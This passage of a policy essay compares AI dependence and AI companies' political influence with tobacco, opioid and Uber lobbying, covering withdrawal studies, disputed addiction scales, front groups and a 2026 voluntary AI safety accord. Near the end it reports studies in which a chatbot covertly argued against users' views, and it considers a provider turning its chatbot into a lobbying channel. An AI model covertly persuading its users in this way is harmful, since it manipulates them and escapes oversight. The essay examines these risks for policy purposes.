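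A translator might do 10 pages a day with AI and 6 after losing it, but 7 if she had never used it. Her output falls by 4 pages when she loses the tool, but 3 of those are the benefit it gave her and only 1 is lost skill. If she is back at 7 within a month, the loss of skill was temporary. Nobody can observe how much someone who has used AI would have produced if they had never used it, so researchers need a comparison group that never had the tool.

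People who stopped using social media for several weeks felt slightly better on average, whereas smokers who quit usually feel worse for the first few weeks. Allcott and colleagues report that leaving Facebook for four weeks raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and that a later study of five weeks off Facebook or Instagram found a gain of about 0.05. But an average taken over a month can hide distress in the first few days or among the heaviest users.

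Most of the evidence on AI concerns performance. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students. Students who had unrestricted use of AI and then lost it scored 17 per cent lower in mathematics than students who had never had it. Here N − B is clearly above zero, though the students had probably failed to learn a skill rather than lost one. A tutoring version that guided students without giving them the answers had little or no such effect, so the effect depended heavily on the design. One test score cannot show whether the students missed the chatbot or how quickly they would have caught up.

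The surveys provide little evidence about actual skill. In one study that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, dependent users doubted their own abilities when they could not use AI, but two other studies of actual skills had contrasting results, much like the research on doctors. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023, but a national outage has no randomly chosen comparison group.

### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

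Psychologists have developed at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. One of them, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder and was tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. Other researchers have adapted questionnaires about smartphones, social media or computers, and one team borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis. The American manual of mental disorders recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction, but not social media.

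Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025, *Addictive Behaviors*) argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that research on chatbot addiction relabels ordinary use as illness. They counted four ChatGPT addiction scales, all modelled on the criteria for substance use. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harmful consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, and research on chatbots has not provided that evidence. They warn of unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

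The questionnaire items give them some support. Dagnino and colleagues, who do think problematic AI use is worth studying, point to one questionnaire that includes both "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first describes a loss of control, but a person could agree with the second because ChatGPT finds the information faster. If researchers add up the answers, a contented heavy user can outscore someone who has tried to quit and failed. Another questionnaire, the Dependence on AI scale, covers fear of becoming obsolete and the need to keep up a modern image, which sound more like career worries than signs of addiction.

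Cut-off points can mislead too. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* defines a high score as one in the top quarter of the sample, so a quarter of the people tested will score high however healthy they are. The scale's developers say that a high score does not indicate clinical addiction, but a headline writer could easily miss that.

The social media experiment shows that people can have signs of addiction without wanting to change their behaviour. 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one mild sign of smartphone addiction, such as checking the phone immediately on waking, and about 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. Those shares add up to 126 per cent, so at least 26 per cent of participants had a mild sign and no wish to change.

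Defenders of the idea reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. They rely partly on users' own accounts. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a study of 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards. Some users wrote that chatbot use crowded out other activities and that they had tried to quit without success. These accounts are evidence of impaired control, one of the things the critics asked for. But people who post about quitting, like the teenagers who wrote about Character.AI, are not typical users, and nobody had examined them clinically.

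Both sides can be right about different people. Some users seem unable to stop, but the questionnaires probably also count as dependent many people who just like the product. A regulator would do better to ignore the total scores and ask about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and trouble at school or work. Comparing x with x* has the advantage of not requiring agreement on what counts as an illness.

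### Losing one provider and losing all of them

How much users lose from a restriction depends partly on what they can use instead, so even a perfect measure of dependence would not be enough to estimate it. A translation agency, for example, might pay an AI provider $500 a month for a system that brings it $4,500 in saved staff time and extra business, a net gain of $4,000 a month. An equally good rival charges the same price, but switching would cost a one-time $6,000, mostly for transferring files, rewriting instructions and testing the results.

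If the government removes only the agency's provider, the agency moves to the rival and loses $6,000. If the government removes every provider for a year, the agency loses its gain of $4,000 a month, or $48,000 in total. It must also reorganise to work by hand, which might cost another $6,000. And if its translators are out of practice, their work might cost $1,000 a month more for the first six months than it did before they had AI.

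| Cost to the agency over a year | One provider removed | Every provider removed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching or reorganising | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Lost value of the product | $0 | $48,000 |
| Translators out of practice | $0 | $6,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $60,000 |

The agency would complain ten times as much about the wider ban, but $48,000 of its $60,000 loss would come from losing a useful tool and only $12,000 from dependence.

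These figures would change if the agency were in the kind of trap that students described on campus. Suppose $1,500 of its monthly gain comes from clients it won from slower agencies. It would lose that advantage if those agencies also had AI, or if nobody did. A ban on everyone would therefore cost the industry less than one would estimate from this agency's accounts, because other agencies would gain the clients it lost. The agency would still lose that money, and would have every reason to say so.

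The small loss in the first column depends on the rival being a true substitute. That looks plausible for the average user, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. It is less plausible for someone attached to one chatbot, as some people were to GPT-4o. The remaining providers might also raise their prices once a competitor has gone.

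A rule that applies to every provider can still cost customers little if it leaves most of the product's value intact. If a safety requirement raised the price of every AI system by $100 a month, the agency would pay $1,200 more a year, a fifth of what it would cost to switch providers.

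## How users and allied groups become political defenders

A translation agency that would lose $60,000 to a ban on AI has a reason to object, but legislators may never hear from it. Writing letters and attending hearings takes time, and an agency that leaves this work to others benefits just as much if they succeed. Smokers had the same problem. A new tax of $1 a pack costs a pack-a-day smoker $365 a year, which is hardly enough to make her organize other smokers. Cigarette companies had far more to lose, so they founded a national association for smokers.

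### The National Smokers Alliance

By the late 1980s, local campaigns for smoke-free laws were succeeding, and R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris began setting up smokers' rights groups to oppose them. R.J. Reynolds's field coordinators recruited members, ran meetings and handed out petitions, letters to newspapers and scripts for calling officials. In July 1993, Philip Morris drafted a plan for a national group, in which it complained that lobbying was getting harder and that even politicians from tobacco states were "losing heart".

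The group became the National Smokers Alliance, a front group (an organisation that appears independent although an industry funds or runs it). Philip Morris supplied almost all the money. Its public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller, planned the group and supplied its president, Thomas Humber, who had handled the firm's Philip Morris account and earlier run government affairs for Brown & Williamson. The Alliance kept its corporate backers' names off its materials, according to a 1994 article by John Stauber, a critic of the public relations industry, which SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* reprints.

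Stauber took much of his detail from the Alliance's own newsletter. The Alliance paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys. In Chicago, 180 recruiters enlisted more than 40,000 members in two months, or about 220 each. Members received stickers to leave in shops and restaurants, stating how much a smoker had just spent there. The Alliance also asked hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to the federal workplace safety agency to oppose a proposed ban on smoking at work.

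The Alliance claimed 300,000 members in 1994. When the National Smokers Alliance (2001) announced that it was closing, it claimed more than 3 million, or about 6 per cent of the 50 million American smokers it said it spoke for. It named Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard as funders, along with small businesses and its own members. Most members probably gave little or nothing. Membership cost $10, so one payment each from 3 million people would have raised $30 million, and Philip Morris would not have had to pay for nearly everything. In July 1999, after Philip Morris withdrew its support, Humber wrote to Lorillard asking for money. Eighteen months later he said that carrying on would have meant "a massive diversion of energy and resources to fundraising".

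*Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the Alliance, found that it succeeded in only some of its campaigns against taxes and regulation. Smokers' groups did especially badly against local smoke-free laws. In 1994 Philip Morris paid for a California ballot measure that would have replaced strict local smoking rules with a weaker state law. Its organisers collected signatures under the name "Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions", but voters rejected the measure by more than two to one.

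Smokers were hard to rally partly because many wanted stricter regulation of cigarettes. Stauber noted that about half of smokers favoured it, perhaps because so many wished they could quit.

The companies also could not use the most sympathetic argument available to smokers, that they were addicted and deserved help or protection. They could still present smokers as people whose rights were at risk, and in the early 1990s the Tobacco Institute tried to bring them under a new law against disability discrimination. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* quotes the Institute's 1992 plan, which called for treating smoking as a "perceived" disability because claiming an actual one would mean accepting an "addiction" label. The Institute budgeted $200,000 for a lawyer to give seminars, write and talk to the press. He reported that one client, with more than 70,000 employees,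 had reversed its policy on hiring smokers.

A British group called Forest had a more mixed origin. Its founder, Christopher Foxley-Norris, brought the idea to British American Tobacco, whose staff told him that the industry had been considering something similar. According to *History of Forest*, a page on the University of Bath's TobaccoTactics website, he hoped the group would fund itself. Its membership drive failed, and tobacco companies covered the start-up costs. Foxley-Norris may have formed his views independently, but few people would have heard them without the companies' money.

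### Groups with their own reasons to help

R.J. Reynolds found it easier to work with organisations that already had members. One of its coordinators recalled that anti-tax groups were natural partners because "a tax is a tax is a tax to these guys". Tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave one such group, Citizens for a Sound Economy, at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002. In 1999 a Philip Morris vice president defended the expense to a colleague by citing several thousand calls to Congress that the group had generated against the planned federal racketeering lawsuit. Congress refused to fund the suit, but the Justice Department found the money elsewhere and sued that September.

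Restaurants and hotels had a commercial reason to resist smoke-free laws because owners feared that smokers would stay at home. Tobacco companies encouraged that fear and gave money to more than 65 hospitality groups (HealthDay, *Report Details Tobacco Industry Efforts Against Smoke-Free Places*, 2002). The owners were probably wrong. Scollo and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in 2003, and the best-designed ones found that smoke-free laws did not reduce restaurants' and bars' business.

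Unions had a weaker stake. In 1984 five of them formed a committee with the tobacco industry, funded by the Tobacco Institute. Only the bakery and tobacco workers' union had many members in the industry, about 17,000 of its 135,000, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Buying Innocence by Association*. Tobacco workers made up less than half of one per cent of the other four, which included the machinists and the carpenters. The committee produced a guide to workplace smoking that accused employers of ulterior motives for restricting it. Workers with no tie to tobacco might still care about an employer's power to set rules for the shop floor.

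The companies' ties with African American organisations were older and closer. Tobacco factories had employed many Black workers, and the companies supported civil rights groups when few other corporations would. UCSF's *Secret documents reveal tobacco industry influence on African American groups* (2002) counts more than 60 African American organisations that took tobacco money, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and the Congressional Black Caucus. The industry asked Black leaders to argue that cigarette taxes hurt their communities and placed their articles in the Black press.

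The argument was partly true, because poor smokers pay a larger share of their income in cigarette tax than rich smokers do. But people who quit pay none, and a 1987 Philip Morris memo estimated that price rises in 1982 and 1983 had led two million adults to quit and kept 600,000 teenagers from starting. The Caucus proposed a 10 per cent rise in the tobacco tax in 1981, but by 1984 it opposed any rise. It is unclear why the Caucus changed its position, or whether donations influenced it.

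Arts institutions had almost no stake in smoking apart from the gifts they received, so they were useful to cigarette companies as opponents of smoking rules because they seemed to have no reason to oppose them. Philip Morris made 1,363 donations in 1991, the largest for $300,000, according to The Washington Post's *PM Donations Target Minority Groups* (1992). The Alvin Ailey dance foundation received $200,920 that year, and The Texas Observer (1993) noted that its representatives had testified in Congress on the industry's side the year before. TobaccoTactics' *CSR* recounts that when New York City was considering a smoking law in 1994, Philip Morris executives telephoned arts institutions they had supported and asked them to speak to the leader of the city council. The city still adopted a smoke-free law the following year.

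### Growers and state budgets

Growers were more sympathetic witnesses than cigarette executives, and politicians from states such as Kentucky and North Carolina needed their votes. For decades a federal quota system limited how much tobacco farmers could grow and kept the price up. Growers wanted to sell expensive American leaf, but the companies increasingly bought cheaper leaf abroad. In 1998 several growers' organisations signed a joint statement of principles with public health groups. Congress ended the quotas in 2004 and compensated quota owners and farmers with about $10 billion over ten years. It gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, though the buyout was only one of many changes by then.

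Governments can also become allies. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Tactics* observes that the industry often has a better reputation in poorer countries where farmers grow tobacco or where cigarette companies pay a large share of taxes.

A state that needs revenue from cigarettes has a reason to oppose a ban, which would end that revenue, but not to oppose every restriction. It can gain from raising the tax, which also reduces smoking. Suppose shops in a state sell 100 million packs a year at $5 each, including $1 of tax, and sales fall 4 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in price. If the state doubles the tax, the price rises by 20 per cent to $6 and sales fall by 8 per cent to 92 million packs, but tax revenue rises from $100 million to $184 million.

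The 1998 settlement gave states another financial stake in cigarette sales. The companies' yearly payments to the states depend on how many cigarettes they ship nationally, so a national fall in smoking costs every state money, while a state that reduces smoking only within its borders loses very little. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its "light" cigarettes. The company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal, and warned that it might then miss a payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

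Many states also raised immediate cash by selling bonds backed by their future settlement payments. With most of these bonds, investors took the risk that smoking would fall faster than expected. Selling them could therefore reduce a state's financial stake in cigarette sales, unless the state had promised to cover a shortfall from its own budget.

### Opioid makers and patient groups

People in severe pain have a much stronger claim on a legislator's sympathy than smokers do. In 2018 the Democratic staff of a US Senate committee published *Fueling an Epidemic*, an investigation led by Senator Claire McCaskill. It found that five opioid manufacturers, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, gave almost $9 million to 14 patient groups and medical societies between 2012 and 2017. Several of these groups had promoted opioids for long-term pain or criticised the CDC's 2016 prescribing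 guideline.

Some opioid makers also promoted "pseudoaddiction". David Weissman and J. David Haddox introduced the term in 1989, in a report on one 17-year-old patient with leukaemia. They argued that his demands for more medicine looked like addiction but came from untreated pain. That can happen, but a doctor who applied the idea widely could read signs of addiction as a reason to raise the dose. Haddox later became an executive at Purdue. Greene and Chambers reviewed the literature in 2015 and found 224 articles that discussed pseudoaddiction and none that had tested whether it existed. Cigarette makers had denied that their customers were addicted, but a drug company could use this theory to treat apparent addiction as a need for more of the product.

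Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act in 2016 without a recorded vote. Previously, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could immediately stop a company's opioid shipments if it saw an imminent danger to the public. The new law required the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat, which is hard when pills may pass through several other hands and take weeks to reach users. The DEA's chief administrative law judge later argued that this made orders to stop shipments almost impossible to justify. Drug distributors and pharmacy chains did much of the lobbying for the law, although its title refers to patients. This makes the law a weaker example of dependent users blocking a restriction, but patients' needs did give legislators a respectable reason to support it.

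Some of the patients' warnings proved right. After the CDC's 2016 guideline, some doctors abruptly stopped prescribing opioids to long-term patients, and in 2019 the FDA warned that stopping suddenly had led to severe pain, distress and suicide. The CDC loosened its advice in 2022. Officials who had dismissed the patient groups because of their funding would have missed this harm.

### Uber and its riders

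Uber had customers who wanted it to stay. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, uses it as a leading example of a company whose business plan depends on changing the law. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law outright, and grows quickly while officials decide what to do. By the time they act, it may have so many customers that a ban would be unpopular. The company then asks those customers for help. An app makes this easy because the company can reach every user through it and let them message an official with one tap.

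Uber's campaigns had mixed results.

| Place and year | What Uber did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | Added an option to its app that showed long waits under a proposed cap on cars and let riders e-mail officials | The city dropped the cap |
| Austin, 2016 | Spent more than $8 million with its rival Lyft on a vote about background checks for drivers | The companies lost with 44 per cent and left the city |
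| New York, 2018 | Campaigned against a new cap | The council passed it |
| California, 2020 | Joined other companies in spending about $200 million on a vote to keep drivers as contractors | The companies won with about 59 per cent |

Riders knew what they would lose, and many of the people who wrote to New York's mayor were presumably sincere. But people who liked Uber did not necessarily support all of its positions. A voter in Austin could like the app and still want fingerprint checks for drivers, much as a smoker could favour a smoking ban. Austin's voters had refused to loosen the city's rules for the companies, but the Texas legislature overrode those rules in 2017, and the companies returned.

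### AI money, coalitions and data centres

AI companies have so far relied more on money than on their users. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration authorities, without mentioning his AI law. This suggests the committee did not expect voters to rally to AI.

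The companies also disagree with one another. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Cigarette companies mostly opposed regulation together for decades, and a divided industry can less easily tell politicians that no rule is workable. Anthropic may also gain from rules that would cost its rivals more, so the donation doesn't prove that it acted in the public interest.

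In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, merged their rival California ballot proposals on children's use of chatbots. Press reports that year also described OpenAI as a backer of a child-safety coalition. Unlike the National Smokers Alliance, which opposed restrictions, this coalition campaigned for one, and its parent members had good reasons to want it. OpenAI could still benefit if the rule it supported was milder than the one parents would otherwise have asked for. To judge that, one would need to know who wrote the proposal and whether the coalition's members knew who was funding the coalition.

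Local governments may be steadier allies than users. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission found that the industry supplied from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue in the five localities it examined with established data centres. Much of that revenue comes from a tax on the computers inside the buildings. These lose value within a few years, so local governments need the operators to keep buying new ones. A typical building, however, employs only about 50 workers once it is running, compared with about 1,500 at the height of construction.

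Revenue from data centres gives county officials a reason to defend continued investment, but much less reason to care about a rule on how chatbots treat teenagers. Many residents also oppose new data centres because of noise, land use and electricity bills, so a county's dependence on the revenue can divide its voters.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists social dependence on AI and AI companies' political influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates dependence as difficult to reverse but company influence as reversible. He expects opposition to restraint to grow as AI enters the economy, the armed forces and daily life, although job losses and misuse could turn people against AI. Barnett writes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such restraint.

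Barnett also suggests that stopping the training of more powerful systems, while letting people keep using the ones they have, could reduce that opposition. Unlike a smoking ban, which takes away a product people already use, a limit on training would leave users with the same chatbot and any attachment or working habits they had built around it. Providers could still argue that the limit would deprive users of future medicines or a better assistant, and investors who had paid for new data centres would lose money at once.

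### What AI users want

AI users, like smokers, may favour limits on a product they use every day. In the schoolwork experiments, many American parents let their own children use AI but would have preferred that no students had it. Half of users would also have given up AI for a month for about the price of lunch, which suggests they have little reason to organise politically to defend it.

In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 80 per cent said yes. If half of all adults were using AI, at least 60 per cent of users must have supported the rules. Even if all of the 20 per cent of adults who did not say yes were users, they would make up only 40 per cent of users.

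The same arithmetic does not show what the heaviest users think. If one adult in five used AI every day, the 20 per cent who did not say yes could in principle include all of them. Those users matter most because they would lose the most and have the strongest reason to write to a legislator. The question was also mild, since a user can want safety rules and still object if the government takes away the system she works with.

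### Persuasion through the product

Philip Morris had to pay students to find smokers in bars, but an AI provider already reaches its users every day through its chatbot and could use it to campaign.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A provider with that ability could talk to millions of people at once, arguing against a bill and answering each person's objections.

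Doing this secretly seems to work much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21. One point could still decide a close vote, but a provider would gain far more by campaigning openly, as Uber did, though everyone could then see the campaign. Users might also be warier of a chatbot arguing about its own maker's regulation than of one arguing about economics.

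A company can also use AI to reach people who never chose to talk to its chatbot. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Such a site, like the National Smokers Alliance, works best when people do not know who paid for it.

### Genuine and manufactured support

Companies have a fair case for campaigning. They know things about their products that legislators do not, and a badly drafted rule can do harm that only people who work with the product will foresee. Users are entitled to defend something they value. Because each user has a small stake, a company may be the only party willing to pay to organise them. Without its money, legislators might hear only from the rule's supporters. Health charities and safety groups also take money from donors who share their aims.

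Funding alone is a poor test of whether a group's views are its own. The American Civil Liberties Union took grants from Philip Morris and defended smokers against discrimination, and a critic accused it of selling its support. Nieman Reports' *The ACLU and the Tobacco Companies* reports that the company's grants made up less than 0.5% of the organisation's revenue. The group has defended unpopular people for a century, so it could easily have taken the same position without the grants. The *Global survey of consumer organizations advocating for safer nicotine products* describes groups that want legal access to vaping products and better information about them. A person who quit cigarettes by vaping has an obvious interest in keeping vapes on sale, regardless of what manufacturers want.

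A better test is what a group would do if the money stopped or if its members learned where it came from. Without industry money, restaurant owners would still have worried about losing customers, and patients would still have been in pain. The National Smokers Alliance claimed 3 million members but closed after losing its main sponsor. It also matters whether members can change the group's position. A patients' organisation's opposition to a prescribing limit is more informative to legislators if the organisation could have voted to support the limit. The smokers whom students signed up in Chicago bars had no such say over Philip Morris's campaign.

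## Disputed evidence, voluntary codes and pre-emption

Cigarette companies also delayed regulation in ways that did not depend on smokers' support. They disputed the science, promised to regulate themselves, and asked higher levels of government to overrule lower ones. More people took up smoking during these delays. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years of its release, so a delay that was short by tobacco's standards could be long enough for AI to become entrenched.

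### The tobacco industry's research committee

In December 1953, soon after scientists showed that cigarette tar painted on mice caused tumours, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It described people's health as a "basic responsibility" of the companies and announced a new body to fund research, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

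Many of the scientists the tobacco industry funded were respected, and much of their work passed peer review. The industry influenced the research mostly by choosing which questions to fund. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) recounts that much of the money went to subjects other than tobacco's effects on health, or to other possible causes of lung cancer, including pet birds. Alexander Spears, a scientist at Lorillard who later ran the company, wrote in 1974 that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation", and not for scientific goals.

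The companies could point to the council's grants as proof that research was continuing, even if the scientists who held them did not share the companies' doubts. When Cummings and colleagues surveyed the grant holders in 1989, nearly all who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease.

Review articles on passive smoking were more favourable to the tobacco industry when their authors had ties to it. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to tobacco companies, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Money may have changed some authors' minds, or the companies may have picked authors who already agreed with them, but legislators would have read the same articles in either case.

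### The 1994 testimony on addiction

On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. One of them, Thomas Sandefur, ran Brown & Williamson, whose general counsel had called nicotine an addictive drug in 1963. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said cigarettes did not meet the classic tests of addiction because they do not intoxicate people.

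The Justice Department investigated the men for perjury but charged none of them. Each had testified about what he believed, so prosecutors would have had to prove that he believed otherwise.

The executives' denials to Congress gained the companies very little time. The leaked Brown & Williamson papers surfaced within weeks, and film of the seven executives with their right hands raised became a lasting embarrassment. By 1994 disputing the evidence on addiction probably did the industry more harm than good, because outsiders could compare the testimony with the companies' own documents.

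### Technology companies' control over research

Social media companies can partly stop outside scientists from studying their users, which cigarette companies could not do with smokers, because the records of what people see and do are on the companies' own computers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that this control, together with research funding, lets technology companies shape the evidence without fraud. A company can keep unwelcome findings private and publish the rest. It can also choose study designs that are unlikely to detect harm, and fund academics whose views it likes.

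The clearest parallel with tobacco comes from Meta. Four employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Lawyers for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had similarly steered scientists away from certain research. Meta replied that any deletions of data would have been to protect children's privacy.

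Statistical choices can also determine whether a result counts as an effect. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if the product has no effect. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with p-values below 0.1. A later study, which Meta ran with outside academics, found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using Facebook before the 2020 election. Its p-value was 0.015, but a correction for testing many outcomes raised it to 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have counted as an effect under the threshold in the well-being study.

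That comparison raises suspicion but doesn't prove misconduct. A study that tests many outcomes should correct for doing so, and two teams can choose different thresholds in good faith. The larger problem is that a company can try several designs privately and publish the results of only one.

Most of these examples concern social media. On AI, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with language models. Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Jones and Sunderland, of the campaign group Issue One, cite a Reuters report that Google's internal reviewers had demanded changes to at least three AI papers to stop them from portraying its technology negatively.

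Outsiders can study a chatbot more easily than a social media feed in one respect, because anyone can send it questions and record the answers. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in eleven models this way. But only the provider can see how millions of people's use changes over months or years, which is the evidence that would reveal dependence. OpenAI voluntarily published some evidence of this kind with the MIT Media Lab.

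Companies could also gain an advantage by overwhelming officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. AI companies therefore do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies through public comments. The researchers did not examine private meetings, where companies may get what they want without citing evidence.

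### Warnings about future risks

Cigarette companies denied their product was dangerous, whereas several AI companies have warned that theirs could be catastrophic. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, considers this a new way of avoiding regulation. He argues that talk of future catastrophe makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and lets companies present themselves as the only ones able to control AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated AI executives' warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

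The order of events does not show that the warnings caused the retreat, and the EU did adopt the AI Act in 2024. Many researchers with no AI product to sell have the same fears. Warnings can also move governments towards regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the American debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking. A cigarette company that had warned of cancer in 1954 would have found it much harder to oppose a warning label ten years later.

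Technology companies can be frank about other dangers, but on dependence they have sounded more like the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril notes that in 2026, experts defending Meta and YouTube against claims of addictive design argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. They may have been partly right, since experts disagree about how much harm social media does. But the companies hold much of the data that could settle the question.

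### Tobacco's advertising code and youth programmes

In April 1964, three months after the Surgeon General's report on lung cancer, the cigarette companies announced an advertising code. They promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21, use models who looked younger than 25, or make health claims without approval. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, could fine a company up to $100,000 for breaking the code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, was then preparing a rule that would have required health warnings on packs and in advertisements.

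Lorillard left the code's enforcement system in 1966, and Meyner's office closed within a few years. The industry kept a code on paper, but R.J. Reynolds advertised Camel with a cartoon animal from the late 1980s. In a 1991 study, 91 per cent of six-year-olds matched the character to a picture of a cigarette. Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996) compared the code with the industry's advertising and concluded that companies had routinely broken it.

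The industry also ran programmes to discourage teenagers from smoking. According to a 1991 Tobacco Institute discussion paper, these programmes supported the Institute's aim of discouraging restrictions on cigarette advertising. They would provide evidence that the industry was acting, strengthen the belief that children smoke because of peer pressure rather than advertising, and help with "seizing the political center". The paper is good evidence of the Institute's motive, though some employees who ran the programmes may sincerely have wanted fewer children to smoke.

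The evidence on results is also poor. Philip Morris launched a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" in 1998. Farrelly and colleagues (2002) surveyed 12-to-17-year-olds and found that those who had seen it thought better of the tobacco industry and were somewhat more likely to intend to smoke. The study did not randomly assign who saw the advertisements, so the campaign may not have caused the difference. But the survey found no sign that the campaign worked, while teenagers who had seen a rival campaign by an independent foundation held more negative views of smoking.

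### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The six companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

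Companies that break the accord face no legal penalty. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) noted that the accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On 3 December the White House said that the six companies in the accord had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The January standards will be more informative, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The standards could require the auditor to test whether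 a model deceives its users, or only to confirm that the company has a policy on deception.

Voluntary commitments can lead to law. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 for handling dangerous capabilities in their models, and Google did so in 2024. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a framework. Legislators could require this partly because companies had already shown that it was practical. The accord could likewise lead to a law on audits by showing that they are practical. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

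Several developments would show whether the accord is leading to a law or being used to prevent one. If the companies support a bill that copies the accord's terms and adds penalties, they are helping to prepare a law. If their lobbyists instead cite the accord as a reason to reject such a bill, they are using it as cigarette companies used the advertising code. Other signs will be what happens to a company that misses a deadline and how free the auditors are to publish what they find.

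The government has so far not published a separate voluntary framework that it uses to review advanced models under an executive order of 2 June, so outsiders cannot judge whether companies keep the promises in it. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

### How pre-emption protected cigarettes

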